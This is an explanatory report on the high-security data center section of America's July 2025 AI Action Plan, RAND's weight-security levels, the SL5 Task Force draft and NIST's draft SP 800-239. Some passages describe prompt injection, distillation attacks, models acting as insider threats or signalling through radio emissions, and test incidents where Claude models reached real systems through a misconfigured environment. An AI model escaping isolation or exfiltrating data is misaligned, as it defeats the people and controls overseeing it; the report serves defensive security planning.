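# High-Security Data Centers in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

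## What the Action Plan asks for, and why

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan lists what federal agencies should do to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, chiefly China, in artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns regulation, energy, research and exports. One short section, headed "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage", covers the facilities where the armed forces and intelligence agencies will run AI. These facilities should be able to withstand the most capable attackers any foreign government can send.

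A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers for users elsewhere. An AI data center holds thousands of specialized chips, with the power and cooling they need. Developers use these centers to train models and then to run them for users, which is called deployment. Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

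The government classifies information, at levels such as Secret and Top Secret, when its release would damage national security. Officials may handle it only in a classified computing environment, meaning computers and networks the government has approved for classified work. An analyst therefore cannot paste an intercepted message into an ordinary chatbot. Instead, a copy of the model, including its weights, has to be installed in the secure building where the data is kept.

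### Origin and legal status

President Trump's Executive Order 14179, issued on 23 January 2025 in the first week of his second term, gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to draw up an action plan. In February NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, invited comments from companies, universities, local governments and the public in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). It received more than 10,000, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The plan has three authors: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also serving as national security adviser.

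The Action Plan does not have the force of law. On the day it came out, Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* noted that it is not an executive order and only recommends actions. It also provides no funding, since Congress controls spending. President Trump turned parts of the plan into instructions that same day by signing three executive orders, on permits for data centers, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. None of the orders addressed the recommendations on high-security data centers.

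### The data center passage

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in an online archive of AI laws and policies, includes the full data center passage. The passage has two sentences of reasoning and two recommended actions.

America's AI Action Plan says that AI systems are "particularly well-suited to processing raw intelligence data today" and that future systems could have vastly greater abilities, so agencies will probably use AI with some of the government's most sensitive data. Raw intelligence data is material that no analyst has yet sorted, such as intercepted calls, satellite images and captured files. Agencies collect far more of it than people can read, so a system that can process it quickly is useful. But that system needs access to a great deal of data at once, and an intruder in it could reach material from many separate sources. Present uses alone would justify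 guarding these systems well, and the prospect of stronger AI mostly increases the harm a breach could do.

The Action Plan also requires the data centers where agencies deploy these models to resist attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This is a demanding standard. Much commercial security is designed to stop criminals, who tend to move on when a target takes too much effort, but a leading state intelligence service can spend years on one target, recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery.

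The phrase also doesn't specify which attacks count. Stealing data, copying a model, secretly altering its answers and cutting the power call for different defenses. Disconnecting a site from outside networks, for example, makes theft harder but doesn't protect the power supply. Whoever writes the standards has to decide which attacks to cover. The requirement applies only to places where agencies deploy models, and the passage doesn't mention the places where companies train them.

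To meet the requirement, the authors recommend new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. They put four bodies in charge:

- the Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025;
- the Intelligence Community, the collective name for the government's 18 intelligence organizations;
- the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president;
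- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The plan calls for industry and, where appropriate, Federally Funded Research and Development Centers to collaborate on the standards. These centers are research organizations that outside institutions run for the government. Breaking Defense reported that the Defense Department would lead the work on the standards. The plan lists the department first but also names three co-leaders, and it does not specify who decides if the four disagree.

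The other action, a single line, is to advance agencies' adoption of classified computing environments "to support scalable and secure AI workloads". It has no assigned leader, though many items in the plan open with "Led by". It also has no measure of success, so an agency could fairly claim to have complied by renting slightly more classified cloud capacity.

Although the passage's heading starts with "Build", neither action is to build anything, and the passage sets no deadline, budget, site or number of facilities. Standards could lead to construction if an agency with money adopted them, and demand for classified computing could persuade a cloud company to add capacity. The plan leaves those later decisions to others.

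### The developer passage

The Action Plan addresses the security of AI companies in a separate section, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations." The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* web page lists that section under innovation and the data center passage under infrastructure. The section's only recommendation is that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and other appropriate intelligence agencies should work with leading American AI developers so that the companies can protect their work from hackers, insiders and other security risks.

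The data center passage is about protecting the government's secrets in the places where agencies run models, while the developer passage is about protecting companies' models and know-how wherever the companies keep them, mostly in commercial offices and data centers. The data center passage is also more ambitious, since it includes a threat to plan against and a set of technical standards. The developer passage offers companies help without specifying what kind or how strong the attackers might be, and companies don't have to accept it.

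Neither passage mentions model weights or the security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. RAND's five-step scale for protecting weights ends at SL5, which is meant to stop the top operations of the most capable states. Readers have drawn the link themselves because the threat in the data center passage closely resembles the one at the top of RAND's scale. The inference is reasonable and the scale is useful, but it doesn't fit exactly because it is about the theft of weights, whereas a government data center would hold secrets worth stealing even if its models' weights were public. The two concerns overlap when an agency trains a custom model on classified data, since the weights may then retain traces of that data.

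### Open weights and fast construction

The plan also promotes open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It describes such models as valuable for startups and academic research, and sees "geostrategic value" in American ones becoming a world standard, though it leaves the decision to publish with the developer. Once a model's weights are public, protecting them from theft serves no purpose. Two days after the plan was published, the *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted a tension between protecting American AI and prioritizing open models. It warned that sharing increasingly powerful models with Chinese laboratories and military bodies could undermine the effort to restrict China's access to American AI.

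That is mostly a problem for the passage on developers. An agency that runs an open model on classified files still has to guard the files, the analysts' questions, the answers and any version of the model it has tuned on secret material, and it has to stop intruders from tampering with the model. Open models suit such agencies rather well because they can be installed on an agency's own machines. The plan says that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to the vendor of a closed model.

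The hard part for developers is deciding which models to publish. In March, the Institute for Progress (2025), an innovation policy think tank, had suggested securing models whose abilities favor attackers, in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and supporting openness for the rest. The plan's section on open models does not make this distinction.

To speed up construction, the plan recommends exemptions from environmental review and access to federal land for data centers in general. The security guardrails it attaches say that hardware and software from adversaries should stay out of the computing, energy and telecommunications systems behind American AI. This closes one route for a state attacker, but it doesn't address others, such as bribing an employee. The Institute for Progress had described the underlying problem as a market failure, because AI companies are racing one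 another and a company that invests enough to keep out China's best hackers risks falling behind those that don't.

The plan also recommends agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Much of that computing would presumably sit in buildings not designed to the high-security standards, and the military could end up relying on them.

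### Earlier requests and a revoked order

Several of these ideas had reached the White House by March 2025, in responses to the request for comments. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, asked the administration to direct NIST to write "next-generation cyber and physical security standards" for the clusters of machines on which developers train and run AI. It also asked for standards for confidential computing, which keeps weights and user data encrypted even while chips process them, as well as channels for sharing threat intelligence, faster security clearances, and purchasing rules that reward better security. Anthropic argued that a rival that stole a single frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, would obtain the product of chips that US export controls deny it. The company separately asked for classified computing on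 which the government could test powerful models.

OpenAI's submission, signed by its vice president of global affairs (Lehane, 2025), dealt more with how agencies could use AI. OpenAI proposed training custom models on classified datasets for work with no commercial market, such as geospatial intelligence and classified nuclear tasks. This would probably mean placing weights on government premises alongside a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI wanted the government to fund right away. The company also asked for faster facility clearances, which companies need for classified work and which can take a year or longer to get.

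The Institute for Progress came closest to asking for an actual facility, recommending that the Defense Department build and operate a pilot AI cluster at SL4, one step below the top of RAND's scale. It argued that no AI training data center had reached that level, and that existing classified data centers could not serve as models because they had not needed the performance and scale of an AI cluster. It also proposed giving private builders fast permits in special zones in return for security commitments.

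The Action Plan matches only some of these requests. It includes new standards and wider use of classified computing, but the data center passage has no pilot cluster or funding, and the permitting section has no comparable bargain. The larger change is that the plan narrows who the standards are for. Anthropic had asked for standards that covered developers' own clusters, but the plan's heading limits the subject to military and intelligence use. The action itself refers only to "high-security AI data centers", so a company could still use the standards. There were more than 10,000 submissions, and the public record does not establish which of them prompted which line.

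The Biden administration had taken a different approach just before it left office, in Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). President Biden instructed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The leases would require tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security that protected property at the site, "including AI model weights". NIST and its AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, had to identify the standards and develop security guidelines for training and operating frontier AI. The order set targets of starting construction by January 2026 and reaching full operation by the end of 2027.

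President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on the day the Action Plan came out. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the order that revoked it, has no equivalent security standards for tenants. The new order, Executive Order 14318, makes a data center that "protects national security" eligible for faster permits and financial support if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work. It also provides for leases on military bases. A very large high-security data center could benefit from both provisions, but a smaller classified one would fall outside the order's definition of a data center project. The government thus dropped a scheme that would have protected model weights at some private sites on a schedule. It adopted the Action Plan's goal of resisting the strongest attackers, which covers only the government's own use of AI and has no deadlines.

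### First reactions

Few early commentators said much about either passage. Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025) collected responses to the plan's military provisions and covered testing grounds, emergency access to computing, and training, but not secure data centers. CSET summarized both passages and listed better security for laboratories and data centers among the popular requests that the plan included. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed, in general terms, the strengthening of "security coordination" and noted that many of the recommendations matched the company's submission. It criticized the plan over chip exports to China and the lack of transparency rules for developers.

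The Institute for Security and Technology responded most directly. It welcomed the closer work with companies and the new standards, but objected that "private sector frontier AI labs also need such protections". The institute had a stake in the matter, since it had convened an industry task force that had already drafted an initial SL5 standard. Its objection is still strong, because if a developer keeps copies of a model in ordinary commercial data centers, a foreign service could try to steal the weights there instead of attacking the hardened government site. The institute also warned that a model might itself act as an insider threat, which neither passage mentions.

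OpenAI (2025) returned to the subject in October, when it told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that it was pleased the plan recognized AI as critical to national interests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout* reported that the company had also proposed a "Classified Stargate", named after its commercial data center program, in which private investors would fund data centers for classified AI work and the government would accredit them. This would supply the funding that the plan's data center passage doesn't provide, but the government would then depend on private investors for facilities that hold some of its most sensitive data.

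## RAND's security levels and what stopping a top state attack would take

The builders of a high-security data center need to know how much protection is enough, but the Action Plan's only guidance is a phrase about determined and capable states. The most detailed public answer is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sets out what an AI developer would have to do to keep increasingly strong attackers from stealing a model's weights.

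### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They compiled 38 attack routes in nine categories. Four categories cover fairly ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system and bypassing it. The other five cover eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks; physical entry, up to an armed break-in; tampering through suppliers; bribing, blackmailing or planting staff; and attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The researchers listed a route if they found a real case of it, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

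RAND also sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skills behind an operation. The experts scored how feasible each attack route was for each class, from 1 to 5, usually against an average technology company with basic defenses. RAND used these scores to help decide the level at which each defense should first appear. For example, if a route scores above 1 for OC3 attackers but not for weaker ones, the defenses against it first appear at SL3. After more rounds with the experts, RAND produced a benchmark for each level, a list of the minimum measures a system at that level would probably need. Each list includes all the measures for the levels below.

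| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Access controls, multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through restricted software, an insider threat program, two independent layers of security |
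| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The expert judgments are least reliable at the top of the scale, which is the part that matters for the Action Plan. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed widely about the strongest states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's SL5 list is a compromise among people who disagreed about whether it was necessary and whether it would work.

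### Why the plan's wording points to SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use infrastructure and access that their government has built up over decades.

According to RAND, the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of their operations reach OC5. The same intelligence service can therefore appear in either class, depending on how badly it wants the target. The Action Plan refers to the "most determined and capable nation-state actors." Capability alone could mean SL4, which should stop the routine operations of these services, but the word "determined" points to SL5. A data center that processes raw intelligence for the American military seems a likely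 target for one of a rival's few OC5 operations.

SL5 is still a weaker standard than the one in the plan. RAND defines systems at the four lower levels as ones that can "likely" thwart their attackers, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

RAND focuses on the theft of weights and doesn't cover sabotage, outages or an agency's classified files. Its SL5 benchmark does call for protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most tightly held Top Secret information. But at SL5 RAND also puts security well ahead of availability, and even bars staff from connecting outside equipment to fix a critical fault. That is sensible for a company that fears theft more than downtime, though a military command that relies on the system during a war might well put availability first.

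### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

RAND listed measures but did not design the systems that would carry them out. Since March 2025 the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, has been trying to design them. Its technical group has about 100 members from AI companies, government and data center operators. The task force wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

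Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026. It is an overlay, which means it adapts an existing catalog of security controls, NIST's SP 800-53, to a special setting. This version covers only what organizations must arrange years ahead, such as buildings and chips. Its main use case is a company whose models are close to automating AI research, so an intelligence agency would have to adapt it. In one respect the standard suits an agency better than RAND's report does, because its aims include keeping models available and free of tampering as well as secret.

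The outermost part of the design is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. It can span several sites over encrypted links, each of which runs through two encryption devices from different suppliers so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. New data waits in a separate staging area while software checks it for material that could corrupt or hijack a model, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. This is probably a worse problem for an intelligence agency than for a company, because intercepted messages and captured files come from adversaries, who could plant hostile content in whatever they expect the agency to collect.

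This network contains smaller networks, called Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models. Training, fine-tuning and everyday use happen there. An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write and run code interactively inside it. Research experiments that a model designs and runs itself take place outside the enclave, in confined machines on the wider network. Each enclave must fit in a single facility.

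Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. Weights are far larger than most answers, so a slow enough connection can carry the answers but would take impractically long to copy the weights. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief with full control of a 1 gigabit per second connection could copy them in about 4.4 hours, but at 1 megabit per second it would take about 185 days. The slower connection could still carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text every second, enough for thousands of people to read answers at once.

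The cap works even when nobody notices the theft. But section 3.9 of the draft leaves each organization to choose a number that suits its model's size and its likely attackers. Thiergart and colleagues also assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they call for other controls where that isn't true. A thief might get the weights out sooner by compressing them. In the example, a copy a quarter of the size would take about 46 days.

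The cap protects documents much less than it protects models. One megabit per second comes to almost 11 gigabytes a day, enough for a great many intelligence reports. An agency that copied the design would protect its models fairly well but would need something else to protect its files.

Companies also have to protect their research secrets, the techniques behind better models. A brief conversation or a few lines of code can give some of these away, according to RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 attack routes and proposes a separate five-level scale centered on compartmentalization, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the top two levels, companies might have to restrict researchers' travel, remote work and communication.

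For buildings, the draft borrows from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through interlocking doors that keep anyone from slipping in behind them. Wireless devices are not allowed inside. Electronics give off faint radio signals that a spy can sometimes turn back into data, so the rooms have radio shielding, and the racks holding protected models have their own. The rack specification calls for shielding that cuts a signal by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of its power. Thiergart and colleagues worry that spies outside the building could pick up these emissions, and that an advanced model might learn to send messages through them.

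The chips have to protect the weights even from the computers they sit in. In an ordinary server, an attacker who takes over the host, meaning the main processor and its software, can often read the data that the attached AI chips are processing. In the draft's design, data reaches the chip encrypted. The chip decrypts it internally and encrypts the results before the host can see them. It also encrypts what it sends to other chips and rejects unsigned code. Current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the main processor, and commercial designs generally aren't designed to resist physical attacks. They also don't stop an attacker from combining individually harmless operations to smuggle data out.

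Other equipment is also a weak point. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report based on more than 100 interviews, found that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturing for key data center components. The draft calls for tests for counterfeits, physical inspection and, where possible, more than one supplier.

Finally, the draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the long disclosure form the government uses for clearances, and candidates for the top two levels also have interviews. Only people at the highest level can enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need two people's approval. These controls make one bribed employee much less dangerous, though two working together could still get around them.

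### Feasibility, cost and speed

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, proposed a government effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). Nevo argued that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top state operation. Under the proposal, CAISI and the Defense and Energy departments would first study feasibility, including whether existing sites could be converted. Either Defense or Energy would then back small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch. Full-scale facilities would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

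The large figure can be misleading when applied to the Action Plan, whose standard covers places where agencies deploy models. Nevo's pilot is closer to that use. He suggested that pilots could handle sensitive work for government clients, but didn't estimate their cost.

The usual objection to these measures is that they would slow AI development. In *Security*, a talk given while the task force was still at an early stage, Thiergart (2025) accepted much of this objection. She said that government clearances take too long for the industry and that many of its technical staff aren't American citizens. She added that strict compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center. She recommended reusing and adapting what the government already has where possible, and building new solutions where necessary.

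Nevo answers that the country can develop the tools now and leave them switched off until a model is important enough to justify them, which he thinks doesn't slow anyone down. That is convincing for things like screening procedures and software, but less so for buildings and chips, which somebody has to order and pay for years before knowing whether they will be needed. Switching the system on would also bring back the drawbacks that Thiergart described. Preparing early mainly allows the country to make that choice quickly.

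Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in May 2026 that it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and run workloads in it to measure the loss in productivity. It gave no figure for the loss, and it had not built matching physical security. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". This suggests that isolation is easier for running a model than for the research around it, which is encouraging for government sites that only need to run one.

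Thiergart and colleagues list several doubts about their own design. They don't know whether private vetting can ever be good enough, since companies lack the government's legal powers and records. Chips with the necessary features may not arrive in time. Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure, even with two encryption devices in a row. If so, large amounts of data would have to be carried between sites on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training a model across several sites.

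An intelligence agency would have an advantage on some of these points. It has cleared staff and can use encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency, which meet a higher standard than the draft requires. But it would probably depend on the same commercial chips. Clearances and secure rooms haven't always been enough either. RAND listed several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that had suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security.

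Another doubt is whether SL5 is worth having if China is catching up and releasing its own weights for free. Thiergart replied that rivals with similar models would have more reason to sabotage each other, and that other capable states would still have reasons to attack.

### AI-assisted attacks and developers' current security

RAND's scale is based on the assumption that only states can use some attack methods, such as a large stock of zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about). AI is making that assumption less safe. In May 2025 Thiergart pointed out that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find such a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of a 32-step attack in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to the security company ZeroFox (2026).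 Anthropic argued in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) that the danger goes beyond new exploits, because AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets, with fewer resources, at every stage of an operation.

If this continues, a criminal group could do things RAND expected only states to do, and the SL3 measures would no longer stop the attackers they were designed for. Guards, air gaps and hardware caps should hold up better because they don't depend on flawless software. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but Nevo expects them to be slower because they have to evaluate and approve new tools before relying on them. An enclave that runs only tested and signed code may be slower than most, since even urgent repairs have to be tested and signed.

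Isolation can also fail through a simple mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during testing. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfiguration in another organization's test environment had left them with internet access. Thiergart and colleagues count a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat, but version 0.1 has no measures aimed specifically at it.

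The security of AI companies matters to the government because attackers can target less secure copies of a model's weights, which RAND counts as a separate attack route. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have parts of SL4, and that some were well below this. She stressed that the estimate was informal and that companies don't publish their levels. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier developers doesn't reach SL5.

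Public commitments were also modest. Nevo found in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments for models with comparable risks. In its 2026 roadmap, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and said it hoped and expected its current measures to remain sufficient. But AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows developers' safety plans, had criticized Anthropic's security standard for excluding insiders who can request access to systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 explicitly includes insiders, so meeting Anthropic's standard wouldn't by itself satisfy SL3.

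Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once models can automate the work of top research teams. That is one level below what Thiergart and colleagues want in much the same situation, and Anthropic declines to commit to it alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an older version of the policy required the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, but Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Anthropic's roadmap said its models could plausibly automate such research as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the SL5 Task Force's target date.

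## Writing the technical standards

Data center operators already had many security standards to follow when the Action Plan recommended new ones. Federal agencies use NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, and many companies hire auditors to check their compliance with ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 report from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), compares these and other common standards with the way a frontier training site works. It concludes that the standards were written for other kinds of site.

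### Gaps in the existing standards

The common standards mostly rely on operators being able to inspect traffic where it enters or leaves a site. But during training, developers split a model across thousands of chips that constantly pass partial results to one another, so most of the data moves within the site. The networks between the chips lack the usual inspection points, and ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle the volume. An intruder who got past the checks at the site's boundary could go unnoticed for a long time.

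The standards also have too little on checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that developers save so that they can resume training after a crash. Each checkpoint is a portable set of the model's weights, so a thief who reached the backup store wouldn't need to break into the chips. A saboteur could also corrupt the finished model by altering a checkpoint.

Another gap concerns the controller on each server's main board that lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system, so security software running on that system may not detect an attack on the controller. FAI warns that a break-in through these controllers and the software that manages them could spread across a whole cluster.

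FAI recommends building on the old standards, which work well in the settings they came from. It suggests starting with the strictest set of controls in SP 800-53 and writing an overlay for AI. Until that overlay exists, operators should treat checkpoint stores and management networks as some of their most sensitive systems.

The analysis covers single-owner sites that train frontier models, whereas the data center passage is about sites where agencies run models. Some of the gaps matter less at the agency sites. A site that only runs models holds finished weights but no half-trained checkpoints. Agencies also have their own rules against leaking radio signals, a risk that FAI found commercial standards rarely cover well. The controllers are a problem at both kinds of site.

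The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, consulted 21 security experts and also found no standard specifically for AI data centers. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends developing one in phases, starting with a baseline of current best practice.

### NIST's draft of July 2026

NIST chose a similar approach. In a March 2026 presentation, it described plans to hold a workshop, analyze the gaps in existing standards, draft a baseline standard with "higher-security add-ons", and publish an overlay (NIST, 2026). It also wanted to balance security against construction delays and everyday inconvenience. Protection against the most capable states would presumably come in the add-ons, so an agency that adopted only the baseline might fall well short of the Action Plan's goal.

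The gap analysis appeared as draft SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026, just over a year after the Action Plan. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), Yang Guo of NIST's computer security division and Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI compare AI data centers with the supercomputers that scientists use for large simulations. NIST had already published a threat analysis and a security overlay for supercomputers. Both kinds of site link large numbers of processors with fast networks, so NIST can reuse much of that work and concentrate on the differences.

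The comparison divides each kind of site into four zones.

| Zone | In a supercomputer | What changes in an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Runs scientific calculations in parallel | Trains and runs models on densely packed AI chips |
| Storage | Holds very large datasets in fast file systems | Also holds models and raw material such as video, and often draws on outside sources |
| Access | Checks users' identities and transfers their data | Also receives requests to models, directs them to servers, and filters and records them |
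| Management | Configures, schedules and monitors the machines | Does more monitoring, logging and checking of compliance |

The access zone changes most. An AI service may take requests from many people and programs and fetch new documents while writing an answer. Each connection gives an attacker another way in. A classified site would have fewer users, all with clearances, but it would still have to bring in material from outside.

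The comparison is imperfect partly because NIST's supercomputer guidance grew out of scientific computing, where top foreign intelligence services aren't usually the main concern. Guo and Tomlinson mention state-sponsored attackers but don't specify a class of attacker that a site must be able to stop.

### Threats and remedies in the draft

Guo and Tomlinson discuss 14 threats and challenges. Some are engineering problems that would exist even if no one attacked the data center. Hardware in a very large cluster fails daily and sometimes hourly, and a defective chip can return wrong results without anyone noticing.

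Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls hardware, is among the most serious targets because malicious code there can survive when staff erase a disk or reinstall the operating system. The server controllers that worried FAI can change a machine's startup settings and install new firmware, so an attacker who takes one over may be able to plant such code.

Shared hardware brings other risks. If a chip's memory isn't properly cleared between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can disturb the memory of AI chips enough to make a model much less accurate. Sharing creates what the draft calls a three-way "Trust Dilemma": users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators must guard against malicious code from customers. An agency could avoid some of these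 risks by refusing to share machines, but it would then pay for capacity that sometimes sits idle.

Some attacks require only the ability to query a model. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Encrypting the weights or limiting how fast they can be transferred out doesn't prevent this. In prompt injection, hostile text in a request or document causes a model to ignore its instructions and perhaps reveal private information.

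Attackers can also tamper with hardware, software, training data or ready-made models before they reach the site. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a widely used AI programming framework, with a malicious add-on called torchtriton. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) as possible insiders, alongside employees and contractors.

Most of the remedies in section 4 of the draft are general. Operators should record users' prompts and models' answers, and have AI tools screen the prompts for signs of attack. They should adopt "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and program continuously instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. A tamper-resistant component should verify each server's software before it runs, which helps against firmware attacks, and confidential computing should keep data encrypted during use.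 A person should approve critical steps, such as deploying a new model. The rest of the section covers recovery from hardware failures and the case for planning security and compliance checks from the start.

These practices are sensible, but a builder couldn't use them as specifications and an inspector couldn't test a site against them. The SL5 draft, by contrast, gives a figure for how much radio shielding a rack needs. Guo and Tomlinson mention the strongest measures only in passing, noting that operators may sometimes need an air gap and that some high-security sites could limit the speed of data going in and out.

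They are also too optimistic about zero trust, which they say prevents an attacker from stealing a model even after compromising one component. Zero trust makes theft harder, but the attackers described in the Action Plan could compromise several components or find a flaw in the system that checks access requests.

### Scope and authority

Guo and Tomlinson present their draft as groundwork for later guidelines. It covers only the computing environment, leaving the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a related project. The draft describes supply-chain and insider threats, but fuller guidance on them will have to come from elsewhere. These omissions matter a great deal for the Action Plan's data center passage because state attackers don't rely on networks alone.

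NIST writes security standards for ordinary federal systems, but by law they also don't apply to national security systems, a category that includes military and intelligence systems, unless the officials in charge of those systems expressly approve. The data center passage is about national security systems, so the agencies that run classified AI could decline to use even an excellent NIST standard.

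The draft is voluntary for private companies, but procurement rules could make it binding on many federal contractors once NIST finishes it. Those rules already bind many contractors to SP 800-53, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The firm also notes that the draft treats security as a shared responsibility of operators, users and model owners, but focuses mostly on operators.

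NIST accepted comments until 25 September 2026. It isn't clear what companies and agencies said, or how far NIST has got with a revision.

### The July workshop and its rival drafts

NIST held its workshop online on 22 and 23 July, a few days before it published the draft. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* page lists the Defense Department's supercomputing program as a co-organizer, and the workshop schedule (NIST, 2026) lists opening remarks from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Three of the four bodies that the Action Plan put in charge of the standards therefore had some part in the event. The fourth, the National Security Council, wasn't on the schedule.

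Speakers came from cloud, chip and security companies, including Amazon Web Services, Qualcomm and CrowdStrike, and from universities and a national laboratory. None represented OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the developers with the most valuable weights, although their staff may have attended.

At the session on standards, Lisa Thiergart was due to present the SL5 overlay, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as a standard that must fit the way developers work and allow for updates. RAND's Jair Aguirre was scheduled to speak on an "SL3 Standard", which is two levels lower on RAND's scale and is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Guo and Tomlinson followed with talks on the computing environment and on CAISI's framework for a wider data center standard.

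The drafts from RAND and the SL5 Task Force could complement each other. An SL3 standard would be cheaper to meet and could serve as the baseline in NIST's plan, with measures from the SL5 overlay as add-ons. NIST's March plan doesn't commit the agency to either draft. SL3 would be far too low for the Action Plan's passage on high-security data centers.

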